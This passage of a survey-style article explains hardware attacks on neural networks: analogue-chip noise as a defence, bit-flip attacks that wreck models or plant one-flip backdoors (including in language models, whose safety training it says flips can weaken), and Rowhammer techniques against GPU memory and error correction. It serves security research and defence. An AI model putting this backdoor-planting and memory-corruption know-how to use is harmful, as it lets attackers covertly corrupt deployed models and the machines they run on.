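If two devices in a column have conductances of 50 and 100 microsiemens and receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts, they pass 5 and 20 microamperes, and the column carries the sum, 25 microamperes. A grid with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications in one step. Because conductance cannot be negative, designers use separate devices for positive and negative weights and subtract one current from the other.

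A digital circuit treats any voltage near the upper level as a 1, which removes small disturbances at every step. Analogue circuits have no such gap between levels, as *Improving the robustness of analog deep neural networks* points out, so noise and programming errors go straight into the result. There are several sources:

- Programming error. The device ends up with a slightly different conductance from the one intended, and keeps that error until someone reprograms it.
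- Read noise. The conductance fluctuates, so the same input gives a slightly different current each time.
- Drift. In phase-change memory, which stores a weight in a material that is partly crystalline and partly glassy, the conductance falls over days and weeks.
- Wires and converters. The wires have resistance, so distant devices receive less voltage, and the converters at either end round the values.

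If the second device in the example is programmed 10% too high, the column carries 27 microamperes instead of 25. Independent errors partly cancel in a long column, but voltage loss along the wires does not, and it worsens as the grid grows. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys remedies, such as spreading the bits of one weight over several devices, and weighs them against their overheads.

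### Training the model to expect noise

Noise-aware training adds random errors to the weights during each forward pass. This favours weights that still give good answers when changed slightly, so a small error in conductance does little harm. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, added a realistic model of the grid to this process and reported significantly better results than earlier retraining methods.

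In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) report the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network on an IBM phase-change chip. The network scored 88.4% in floating point on digital hardware. After noise-aware training, it scored 87.8% on the same hardware and 84.3% on the chip. The training used noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, on a scale where the weights are of order 1. In simulations, weight noise of about that size lowered accuracy by one percentage point, and noise three times as strong lowered it by 20 points.

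Drift lowers accuracy further over time. In another simulation, the network's accuracy fell from 87.1% just after programming to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week. A device that has to work for years would therefore need regular recalibration.

### The IBM test of noise as a defence

If a chip makes small calculation errors, an attack designed for exact arithmetic may fail. Simulations had suggested this for some years before Lammie and colleagues tested it on real hardware. Their chip has 64 cores, each with a 256 by 256 grid of weights, for a total of about 4.2 million weights.

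The researchers used PGD, the Square attack and OnePixel, which changes only one or a few pixels. They measured each attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack made the network misclassify. This rate does not simply reflect a model's accuracy. While training raised the floating-point network's accuracy from 64% to 88%, the success rate of a short PGD attack stayed at about 85% to 86%.

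All three attacks succeeded most often against the original floating-point network, less often against the noise-trained network in floating point, still less often against a simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights, and least often against the analogue chip. In simulations, the analogue chip's advantage also appeared with a larger image classifier and a 125-million-parameter language model.

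Part of the gain comes from the training and would be available on any digital chip. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) found a similar benefit for another family of analogue devices, even when the training only roughly matched the hardware's errors.

Lammie and colleagues then simulated each kind of noise separately, at a strength that lowered accuracy by five percentage points. Noise added to the output currents gave more protection than noise in the weights. An error fixed once at programming gave as much protection as noise that changed with every calculation. This second result counts against the idea that randomness defeats the attacker, because a fixed error only turns the model into a slightly different fixed model, which an attacker can measure.

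The researchers therefore also gave the attacker full access to the chip. The attacker ran each picture through the real hardware, recorded the inputs to every layer, and estimated the actual conductances from 2,000 test calculations per grid. The attacker then built a digital copy from these measurements and used it to compute the gradients. These attacks worked better on the chip than attacks prepared on a general simulation of it, but less well than comparable attacks on the digital accelerator.

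Lammie and colleagues conclude that the noise is an effective defence at no additional hardware cost, though they expect the protection to shrink as manufacturers make the devices more precise. The noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures from 88.4% to 84.3%, which means about a third more errors.

### Attackers who average or use the same hardware

Random noise can hide the gradient from a single measurement, but not from many. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the study of masked gradients by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, used the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

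∇E[f(x)] = E[∇f(x)]

The attacker runs the same picture through the noisy model repeatedly and averages the gradients. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes the same method for networks with random weights or activations, which are similar to analogue chips. Suppose the noise in one pixel's gradient is three times as large as the gradient itself. A single run then gives the right sign with a probability of 63%. Averaging 100 runs makes the noise ten times smaller and raises the probability to more than 99.9%.

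The attack in the IBM study averaged out some of the noise when estimating the conductances, but Lammie and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over repeated runs. Their result therefore shows that one reasonable attack is weaker on the chip, but not how much protection would remain against an attacker who averaged gradients this way. Such averaging takes time, and the conductances drift during the attack.

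Errors that do not change from run to run require a different method, attacking with the hardware in the loop. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated such attacks on grids of resistive memory, treating the errors as a fixed function of the voltages and conductances. The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model on the least exact of their three grids. Without an attack, the model scored 92.4% on digital hardware and 88.3% on this grid.

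| Attack | Digital model | Analogue model, attacker assumes exact arithmetic | Analogue model, attacker has the same hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with known weights, ε = 1/255 | 19.6% | 55.0% | 28.8% |
| PGD with known weights, ε = 2/255 | 0.5% | 17.2% | 1.9% |
| PGD through surrogate models, ε = 4/255 | 18.9% | 30.4% | 1.3% |

Most of the protection disappears once the attacker has the same hardware. In the last row, the analogue model does far worse than the digital one against an attacker who needed only the model's output scores, with no probes inside the chip. Roy and colleagues also tried rounding the input picture to 4 bits on ordinary digital hardware. When the attacker didn't know about the rounding, this gave 55.3% against the attack in the first row, practically the same as the analogue grid. Coarse rounding mostly hides the gradient, so matching its result is little reason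 to recommend the analogue grid as a defence.

An attacker can do worse with the wrong analogue hardware than with none. On the most exact grid, attacks computed for the least exact one left the model with an accuracy of 43.5%, compared with 17.6% for attacks computed for exact arithmetic. Lammie and colleagues similarly argue that adversarial examples made on one chip are specific to it, so an attacker could not use them against many devices. Their own measurements make this doubtful, because attacks prepared on a general simulation of the chip worked about as well on the real chip as on the simulation. Small differences between units of the same product are therefore unlikely to stop an attacker who buys one of them.

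*On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that adversarially trained networks lost on average twice as much accuracy on analogue grids as ordinary networks did, because their internal signals were weaker relative to the noise. The grids raised the adversarially trained networks' accuracy under PGD by 5 to 10 percentage points, but only when the attack budget was larger than the one used in training. The attacker in these tests did not know about the analogue hardware.

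Analogue errors may help an attacker steal the model. In a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, Sapui (2026) simulated grids of resistive and magnetic memory. Variation between devices and fluctuations in their conductance produced data-dependent side-channel signals that were enough to recover the fixed weights.

### Hyperdimensional computing and the limits of error tolerance

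Hyperdimensional computing is a brain-inspired alternative to neural networks that is well known for tolerating errors. It turns each input into a very long vector, for instance 10,000 bits, with the information spread across all the bits. Training combines the vectors of many examples into one stored vector per class. To classify a new input, the device compares its vector with each stored one and picks the class with the most matching bits.

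Two unrelated 10,000-bit vectors match in about 5,000 places, give or take 50. If random faults flip 1,000 bits of a stored vector, an input that matched it perfectly still matches in 9,000 places, far more than it matches the vector for any other class. A neural network with 8-bit weights would rarely still work with errors in a tenth of its bits.

Sapui studied FPGA implementations of this method and found that their tolerance for random errors hides serious physical weaknesses, a problem he calls a "robustness mismatch". In his HyFault attack, he profiled which parts of the computation were sensitive, then disturbed the supply voltage to cause the misclassifications he chose.

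The long vectors spread information over thousands of bits, so thousands of flips in the stored vectors could not change the result. The final comparison condenses that information into one count per class, which probably explains why a single fault there can cause an error. If the correct class has 9,000 matches and a wrong class has 5,000, flipping the bit worth 8,192 in the wrong class's count raises it to 13,192, above the correct class's count.

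The long vectors did not prevent leakage either. Sapui used a neural network trained on power measurements to extract enough information to copy the protected model. He also showed that an attacker can take such measurements remotely, through timing sensors built into the same FPGA. He proposed two defences, masking the data with changing random values and randomising the vectors, so that the power use no longer follows the same pattern from one run to the next.

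## How a few flipped bits change a model

A bit-flip attack changes a model's behaviour by inverting a few chosen bits of its stored weights or code. An attacker can cause the flips with a program that disturbs the memory, or with a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or a sudden change in the supply voltage. With any of these methods, the damage depends on which bits change and how the device stores numbers.

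### Integers and floating-point numbers

Processors normally store signed integers in a form called two's complement. In an 8-bit integer, the lower seven bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit, or sign bit, is worth −128. The number 5 is stored as 00000101, and flipping its sign bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123.

A single flip can move the number by at most 128 steps, and quantisation bases the size of a step on the weights. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) sets the step so that the largest weight in a layer lies 127 steps from zero. One flip can therefore change a weight by only slightly more than the size of the layer's largest weight.

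Floating-point numbers have no such limit, because some of their bits hold an exponent. A 16-bit float has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form an integer e, and ten bits for a fraction m:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e−15) × (1 + m)

For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110, so e = 14 and the value is 2^(−1). Flipping the top exponent bit changes e from 14 to 30, so the value becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead gives about 0.5005.

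Trained weights nearly always lie between −2 and 2, where the top exponent bit is 0, so an attacker can flip that bit to 1 in almost any weight of a floating-point model. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured the harm this does in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the model's accuracy by more than a tenth. In 18 of the models, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable, and in most models a single well-chosen flip removed over 90% of the accuracy. In the five models where they compared flip directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did serious harm.

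About half the weights are not vulnerable because a huge negative weight usually produces a huge negative sum, which the ReLU turns into zero. When Hong and colleagues replaced the ReLU in one small network with a function that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

Testing every bit of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so for the largest models the researchers tested only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 weights. In VGG16, 42.1% of the sampled weights were vulnerable. If only one of the 32 bits in each vulnerable weight is dangerous, flipping a random bit in the model's weights has about a 1.3% chance of doing serious harm.

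Random bit flips do much less damage to quantised models than to floating-point ones. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.6 percentage points. In a floating-point version, flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight ruined the model.

### Searching for the worst bits

To attack a quantised model, Rakin and colleagues had to find the few bits that matter among tens of millions. Their method, called progressive bit search, uses the gradient in much the same way as the attacks on a model's input. The attacker runs a batch of 128 or 256 pictures through the network and computes how much the loss L would change if each weight w rose by one step. The slope for a bit is the slope for its weight multiplied by what the bit is worth:

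∂L/∂b_i = 2^i · ∂L/∂w

The sign bit has a factor of −128 instead of 2^i. Suppose a weight is stored as 5 and each upward step raises the loss by 0.002. Setting the bit worth 64 turns 5 into 69 and should raise the loss by 0.128. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight by twice as much, but downward, which should lower the loss, so the attacker would not flip it.

These slopes are accurate only for small changes, not for a flip of 64 steps, so the search uses them to make a shortlist. In each layer, it picks the bit with the steepest slope, flips it, measures the actual loss on the batch and restores the bit. It then compares the layers, makes the most harmful flip permanent, recomputes all the slopes and starts again. The attacker does not need labelled pictures, because the search measures the loss against the undamaged model's answers.

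The table shows how many bit flips it took to push four 8-bit ImageNet models below 0.2% accuracy. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. Each count is the median of five runs with different images.

| Model | Bits of weight storage | Accuracy before | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
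| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

The paper's summary has ResNet-18 falling from 69.8%, but that is its accuracy before quantisation.

The number of flips needed varies considerably with the images used in the search. On small CIFAR-10 networks with 8-bit weights, runs needed between 6 and 31 flips. Storing the weights in 4 bits gave no clear protection, as those runs needed between 7 and 50 flips.

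Errors near the input can grow as they pass through later layers. In a version of VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues saw less of this pattern in ResNets, where shortcut connections between layers spread the flips useful to an attacker more evenly.

They made all these flips in software and assumed that an attacker could reach any bit. In real memory, only some cells flip, and often in only one direction. *DeepHammer* (2020) added this limit to the search by checking each candidate bit against a map of the cells that can flip. If no cell matches, the search tries the next most harmful bit.

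### Forcing a particular answer

A sign reader that guesses at random will soon attract attention. An attacker may prefer one that works normally except in a chosen case.

The crudest way to force an answer is to change a bias, a constant that the network adds to a unit's sum. If a bit flip adds 20 to the "stop" score for every image, the sign reader will report almost every sign as a stop sign. Rakin and colleagues mention an earlier attack of this type.

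Hong and colleagues looked for bit flips that would make a model misread one chosen picture while reducing its accuracy by less than 5%. In a digit-recognition model with 21,840 weights, a flip in any one of 141 weights could make the model read a chosen 4 as a 6. Fewer weights can cause this kind of targeted error than can wreck the model.

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, which begins during training. An attacker who controls the training can move the finished model close to a decision boundary. The model behaves normally in tests, but a single bit flip after deployment makes it misread one particular input. The attacker needs access to both the training and the device, and the attack affects only that input. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker because the same trigger works on any picture.

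### A backdoor made with one flip

Most backdoors enter a model through its training data, so a manufacturer may find them by inspecting the data or testing the finished model. A backdoor added by flipping bits in a running device does not yet exist when the manufacturer tests the model.

Early attacks needed many flips. Li and colleagues put several earlier methods at around 100 flips and two others at around ten, all for quantised models. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) reported the first complete attack on real hardware. They considered earlier software simulations often unrealistic.

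Li and colleagues reduced the number of flipped bits to one, in models with 32-bit floating-point weights. Their attack, OneFlip, changes a weight in the last layer, which connects a unit in the previous layer to the score for one class. It flips one of the weight's lower exponent bits, because flipping the top one would make the weight so large that the model failed on ordinary pictures, and flipping a fraction bit would change it too little. OneFlip uses only weights that the flip raises to between 1 and 2. For example, 0.75 becomes 1.5 and 0.3 becomes 1.2, but 0.2 cannot be used because flipping any one of its lower exponent bits leaves it below 1.

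A weight of 1.5 does little harm while the unit feeding it has a small output. If that output is 0.1, the flip adds 0.075 to the class's score. The attacker then designs a trigger that raises the unit's output to, say, 10, which adds 10 × 1.5 = 15 points to the class's score. The other classes also receive the larger output, but they gain at most 4 points if their weights for this unit are no more than 0.4.

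Earlier methods chose the trigger first and then looked for bits to suit it. Li and colleagues chose the bit first. They blend a pattern Δ into the picture x using a mask m, which sets how strongly each pixel changes:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Gradient descent adjusts Δ and m together to raise the chosen unit's output, with a penalty on the mask's size to keep the trigger faint. The same trigger works for every weight connected to that unit.

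| Task and network | Accuracy before the flip | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Triggered pictures given the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

These figures cover only the weights in each model that best suited the attack. Li and colleagues kept a weight only if flipping its bit lowered accuracy by at most 0.1% on the attacker's 1,024 sample pictures and the trigger worked on all of them. An attacker would make the same selection, so the figures are a fair measure of the threat, provided that the attacker can flip one of the selected bits in the memory.

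The OneFlip paper compares its method with an older one that needed more than 2,000 flips on the same networks. The comparison somewhat favors OneFlip, because the older method was designed for 8-bit models and had to be adapted to floating point.

Li and colleagues reproduced the flips on two desktop PCs with ordinary memory, but they added the triggers to the test pictures digitally. A trigger on a real road sign would have to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, like the printed patches described earlier, and a faint pattern spread over the whole picture would be hard to print on a sign.

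A flip made while the model is in use changes only the copy in working memory, so reloading a clean model removes it. But if the attacker makes the flip near the end of training, it is saved with the model, and every device that receives the file has the backdoor.

Quantised models are also vulnerable to single bit flips, even though integer weights limit how much a flip can change a value. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% on quantised image models, with no loss of accuracy on average. A change within the weights' normal range can be enough, because a backdoor only needs to shift one class's score when the trigger is present.

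*ROBBIN* (2026) disputes how well such results carry over to other machines. Disturbing a memory chip usually flips other bits besides the intended one, and the extra flips differ from chip to chip. In a 32-bit model, one stray flip in an exponent can destroy the accuracy the attacker was trying to preserve. *ROBBIN* argues that the published success rates typically come from one favourable result on one device. This is a serious objection to the reported reliability, but it doesn't show that the attack fails on a machine whose flips the attacker has already mapped. *BridgeHammer* (2026), which reviews the earlier attacks, says only that one flip can be enough "on some models".

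### Flips in compiled code

The attacks described so far change a model's weights. A framework such as PyTorch stores the structure of a network as data and calls general library routines to run each layer. A deep-learning compiler instead turns the whole network into its own program, whose machine instructions encode the network's structure. Manufacturers use such compilers to run models on phones and embedded processors.

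In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (NDSS security conference, 2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues tested 16 programs made with two widely used compilers, TVM and Glow. They flipped single bits in the code and counted those that reduced an image classifier to guessing, or badly distorted an image generator's pictures, without crashing the program. They found an average of 16,599 such bits per program. The proportion of code bits with these effects ranged from 0.5% in a quantised classifier to 7.5% in the image generator.

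The paper illustrates the effect with a small convolution that uses a two-by-two grid of weights. An inner loop moves across each row of the grid. If a bit flip makes this loop stop after its first pass, the program ignores the right-hand column. The only non-zero weight in the example is in that column, so the result becomes zero.

Quantisation does not protect a model from bit flips in its code, because the instructions are vulnerable whatever number format they process. ResNet-50 had 8,091 vulnerable code bits in its floating-point version and 15,846 in its quantised version, which needs more code.

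An accidental bit flip is unlikely to hit a model's code, because the weights of a model like ResNet-50 take up hundreds of times more memory than the code does. An attacker can target the code without knowing any of the weights.

Chen and colleagues looked for vulnerable bits shared by different models with the same structure. They trained ten versions of each network on random noise with random labels, compiled them and searched for bits that were harmful to flip in all ten. The training mattered because a network with untrained weights responds differently to the same flip. About 70% of the bits found this way were also harmful to flip in the victim model, compared with about 2% of randomly chosen code bits.

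They then made the flips in real DDR4 memory, a common type in PCs. The attack needed 1.4 flips on average, succeeding with the first flip in 71.1% of cases and within three in 95.6%. In his conference talk, Chen compared this with about 12 flips for *DeepHammer*, which also requires the weights.

A failed attempt can crash the program, which the victim may notice. A successful one is also easy to notice because it reduces the classifier to guessing. Chen and colleagues say the method extends to making the classifier assign a chosen class to particular inputs, which would be harder to detect.

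The same weakness can affect models that run in a framework, because they share arithmetic libraries. A single flipped bit in a branch instruction of such a library can corrupt every model that uses it.

### Language models

Early results were mixed on whether a few flipped bits can damage a language model, which has hundreds of times more weights than an image classifier. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) reports that an attack that flipped only the sign bits of floating-point weights caused no obvious loss, while another, GenBFA, caused large drops in 8-bit models with three to ten flips.

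Guo and colleagues looked for single bit flips that keep a weight within its layer's normal range, because an extreme value is easy to detect and can crash the program. If the weights in a layer run from −1 to 1, a flip can turn 0.5 into −0.5 but not into 32,768. They scored each weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest allowed change, then tested the 100 highest-scoring flips. They skipped weights that could not reach this shortlist, so they had to compute only 15,569 scores for a model with 14.8 billion weights.

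The table shows some of their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25%. Each entry gives the accuracy before and after the attack and the number of bits flipped.

| Model | 16-bit weights | 8-bit model, integer weights only | 8-bit model, any weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% to 0%, 1 flip | 63% to 0%, 1 flip | 73% to 0%, 1 flip |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% to 0%, 1 flip | 79% to 8%, 1 flip | 79% to 4%, 1 flip |
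| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% to 0%, 1 flip | 69% to 0%, 1 flip | 69% to 0%, 1 flip |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% to 0%, 1 flip | 64% to 4%, 5 flips | 73% to 0%, 1 flip |

The last two columns differ because an "8-bit" language model rarely stores all its values as integers. The quantisation library leaves biases and the weights that rescale each layer's activations in a 16-bit format, since they take up little memory. When the attack could flip bits in these 16-bit values, one flip was enough in every test. When it was limited to the integers, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three needed three, five and seven flips.

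The rescaling weights are probably attractive targets because each of them multiplies one feature of every word the model processes. The attack's performance on MMLU is consistent with this. It found between 8 and 53 single flips that could each push a 16-bit model's accuracy below chance, but no more than two when it was limited to integer weights.

The "sneaky" in the attack's full name applies only to the size of the altered weight. A model that picked answers at random would still score about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that it no longer gives usable answers, which any user would notice. *SilentStriker* (2025) tries to make attacks on language models stealthier.

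Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 questions per test and reported the best of three runs. Their main experiments change the weights in software, so the results show that these models contain dangerous bits, but not that an attacker could flip them in a particular memory chip. The evidence on this second point is weaker than for the one-flip backdoor or the compiled image models.

Bit flips can also weaken the safety training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests.

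### What the attacker has to know

The attacks in this section need very different amounts of information:

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search | Structure and all weights | 128 or 256 unlabelled pictures |
| OneFlip | Structure and all weights | 1,024 ordinary pictures |
| SBFA | Structure and all weights | 200 examples |
| Flips in compiled code | Structure and compiler | None from the victim |
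| Top exponent bit of any floating-point weight | Only where the weights are stored | None |

The last row is a brute-force attack. By the figures of Hong and colleagues, it would seriously damage VGG16 about 42% of the time.

For models that anyone can download, the attacker already has everything in the second column. OneFlip's project page, *What Are the Prerequisites?*, lists leaked files, insiders and reverse engineering as other ways to get this information. The attacker still needs to run a program on the victim's machine, for instance through malware or a shared server.

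Many private models contain public parts, because developers often take a published network, freeze its early layers and train only the last part for their own task. Hong and colleagues built a traffic-sign reader and a flower classifier this way. Every vulnerable weight they found in the frozen layers was also vulnerable in the new model. An attacker could therefore use the published network to choose which bit to flip, without seeing the layers the developer trained.

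Other researchers have tried to reduce what the attacker must know. *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, describes how to add backdoors to networks the attacker knows only in part, and *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes an attack on language models that needs no gradients, data or weights. Simple rules, such as choosing large weights in the early layers, can sometimes replace the gradient.

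If the model is secret, the attacker can try to recover it through a side channel. The structure is easier to recover than the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues cite several demonstrations of recovering the full structure, and their own attack requires no other knowledge of the model.

The weights are harder to recover. A rough copy that is good enough for designing adversarial examples may not be good enough for a bit-flip attack, which depends on the exact bits in memory. For example, the consecutive integers 63 and 64 are stored as 00111111 and 01000000. Flipping the bit worth 64 turns 63 into 127 and 64 into 0, so if the attacker's estimate of a weight is off by one, the flip can increase a weight they meant to decrease.

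Chen and colleagues state that no existing attack can fully recover a network's weights. They point out that querying a model and stealing weights through memory faults both yield only a copy that behaves similarly, and that the memory-fault methods also need part of the victim's training data. Simulated power measurements by Qaiss and colleagues support this view for larger networks.

That claim is too strong in general, because the chilled-memory attack described earlier recovered the weights. A buyer could use such an attack on their own device to choose which bits to flip in someone else's unit of the same product.

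## Rowhammer attacks on the memory that holds a model

An attacker who knows which bits to flip must still change them in memory they don't have permission to write to. In a Rowhammer attack, an ordinary program on the same computer or graphics card as the model flips bits in one row of memory by rapidly and repeatedly activating nearby rows.

### Charge, rows and refresh

Models too large for on-chip memory sit in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the main memory of PCs, phones and graphics cards. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form rows of one or two kilobytes, and thousands of rows make up a bank. To read any data, the memory controller activates the whole row that holds it, which copies the row into a buffer shared by the bank's rows.

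The charge in a DRAM cell leaks away, so the memory controller regularly refreshes every row by reading it and restoring the full charge. Each activation of a row slightly speeds up the leakage in the rows beside it. If a row is activated enough times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighboring row loses so much charge that the next refresh reads the wrong value and writes it back. Some cells store a 1 as charge and others store a 0 as charge, so the attack can flip bits from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, depending on the cell.

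The number of activations an attack needs has fallen as manufacturers have packed memory cells more closely. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites minimum counts of about 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, the low-power type used in phones. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured 12,300 on a graphics card with GDDR6 memory. A bank on that card can perform about 500,000 activations between two refreshes of the same row, roughly 40 times as many as the attack needs.

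### Target Row Refresh and decoys

Memory manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh (TRR), a circuit inside the memory chip that looks for frequently activated rows and gives their neighbours an extra refresh before any bits flip. A bank has tens of thousands of rows, but the circuit can track only a few at a time.

An attacker can exploit this limit by also activating decoy rows far from the target. The decoys fill the tracker, so the chip refreshes their neighbours while the target keeps losing charge. Decoys use up activations, but the attacker has plenty to spare. According to Hu and colleagues, an attack of this kind in 2020 again caused bit flips in roughly 30% of modern DDR4 modules.

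### The first attacks on models

*DeepHammer* (2020) was an early Rowhammer attack on models in CPU memory. Attacks on graphics memory came later, partly because this memory responds more slowly, refreshes more often and arranges its rows in ways that Nvidia does not publish.

*GPUHammer* demonstrated the first successful Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. Lin and colleagues tested four memory banks on each of three cards, for about 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on a 48-gigabyte RTX A6000 workstation card and none on an A100 server card or a laptop RTX 3080.

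Six of the eight flips went from 0 to 1, the direction that does the most harm in floating-point weights. The researchers used four of these against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four hit the top exponent bit, and one of these reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. The other two hit only fraction bits and always changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

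The large losses are the worst results from 50 attempts per model. In each attempt, the researchers moved the model in memory so that the same weak cell held part of a different weight. All 50 attempts took about half an hour, and eight were enough to destroy nearly all the accuracy on average. None of the eight flips could change the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

The attack also needed favourable conditions. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, the memory's error-correcting code (ECC) was off, and the memory manager immediately reused freed memory, which let the attacker influence where the model was stored.

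### From damaged models to control of the machine

In 2026, several groups used Rowhammer to attack page tables instead of weights. Page tables record the physical memory that each program's addresses refer to. A graphics card keeps these tables in its own memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits. A flip in the right entry can give a program access to its own page table, which it can then rewrite to read or change anything on the card.

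Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and found that nearly all the RTX A6000s were vulnerable. They produced an average of 129 flips per bank, compared with two in the *GPUHammer* study, and used one of these flips to gain access to all the main memory of the host computer. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues (2026), reached a similar result. Its attack produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

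These two attacks take over the host only if its IOMMU is off. The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU is off in default BIOS settings.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, gained root access to the host, which means full control of the computer, with the IOMMU on. Their program used the card to corrupt data that Nvidia's driver on the host trusts. They also read secret encryption keys and a language model's weights from the card's memory. They reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to 0% by altering a single branch instruction in Nvidia's matrix library.

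An attacker with such access can write any value into any weight without having to find a weak memory cell where that weight is stored.

### GPUThor

The University of Toronto group behind *GPUHammer* and *GPUBreach* published a much stronger attack, *GPUThor*, in August 2026 (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They observed that earlier attacks on graphics cards had used most of their activations on decoys, and found a way to activate the rows next to the target 6.6 times as often as *GPUHammer* did while still evading TRR.

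The test hammered four banks on each of four workstation cards for 24 hours per bank, with error correction (ECC) off, and was repeated with the *GPUHammer* method. The last two columns count 16-byte words, the blocks in which these cards correct errors.

| Card | Flips with *GPUHammer* | Flips with *GPUThor* | *GPUThor* flips per gigabyte | Words with two flips | Words with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
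| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The best attack on DDR4 memory in PCs has produced about 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte, so graphics memory is no longer clearly harder to attack than PC memory. With ECC off, the time needed to take control of a computer with an RTX A6000 fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes, including the search for a suitable weak cell.

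Lin and colleagues found no flips on several other cards, including the L4, the RTX 4090 and the A30, which uses a stacked type of memory called HBM2. However, they tested only one gigabyte on each, and a different pattern of activations might work on those cards. The A6000 also seemed fairly resistant in 2025, when the group found only eight flips.

### How error correction handles one, two and three flips

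SECDED, a common kind of ECC, uses extra bits called check bits to correct one wrong bit and detect two in each code word. A code that stores a single bit four times works the same way. Its only valid words, 0000 and 1111, differ in four places.

Suppose the memory holds 0000. One flip gives 0001, which is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the hardware restores 0000. Two flips give 0011, which is equally far from both, so the hardware can only report an error. Three flips give 0111, which is closer to 1111, so the hardware miscorrects it to 1111 and all four bits are wrong.

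SECDED needs far fewer check bits because it protects a longer word. On the RTX A6000, Lin and colleagues inferred that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data, enough for eight 16-bit weights. The card corrects a single flip in any of these weights when it reads the word. It detects two flips but cannot correct them, whether they are in the same weight or different ones. Three flips can look like a single flip elsewhere, so the card may change a fourth bit and continue.

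Nvidia does not publish its error-correcting code, so the details remain uncertain. A full SECDED code for 128 data bits needs nine check bits, but the inferred layout has only eight. If that layout is right, some double flips must produce the same check result as single flips, and the card will miscorrect them.

ECC seemed sufficient in 2025 because two flips rarely landed in the same word. If N flips fall at random among M words, about N²/(2M) words receive two. The four banks tested on the RTX A5000 contain about 16.8 million words, so 94,389 random flips should produce about 266 words with two flips, and the researchers found 306. For the RTX A6000, the formula gives 49, and they found 53.

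The number of double flips therefore grows with the square of the total number of flips. *GPUThor* reports 758 flips per gigabyte for *GDDRHammer*, the strongest earlier attack. At that rate, an attacker would need more than 200 gigabytes of memory to expect one double flip. An attack with 100 times as many flips produces about 10,000 times as many double flips.

### The advice to switch on ECC

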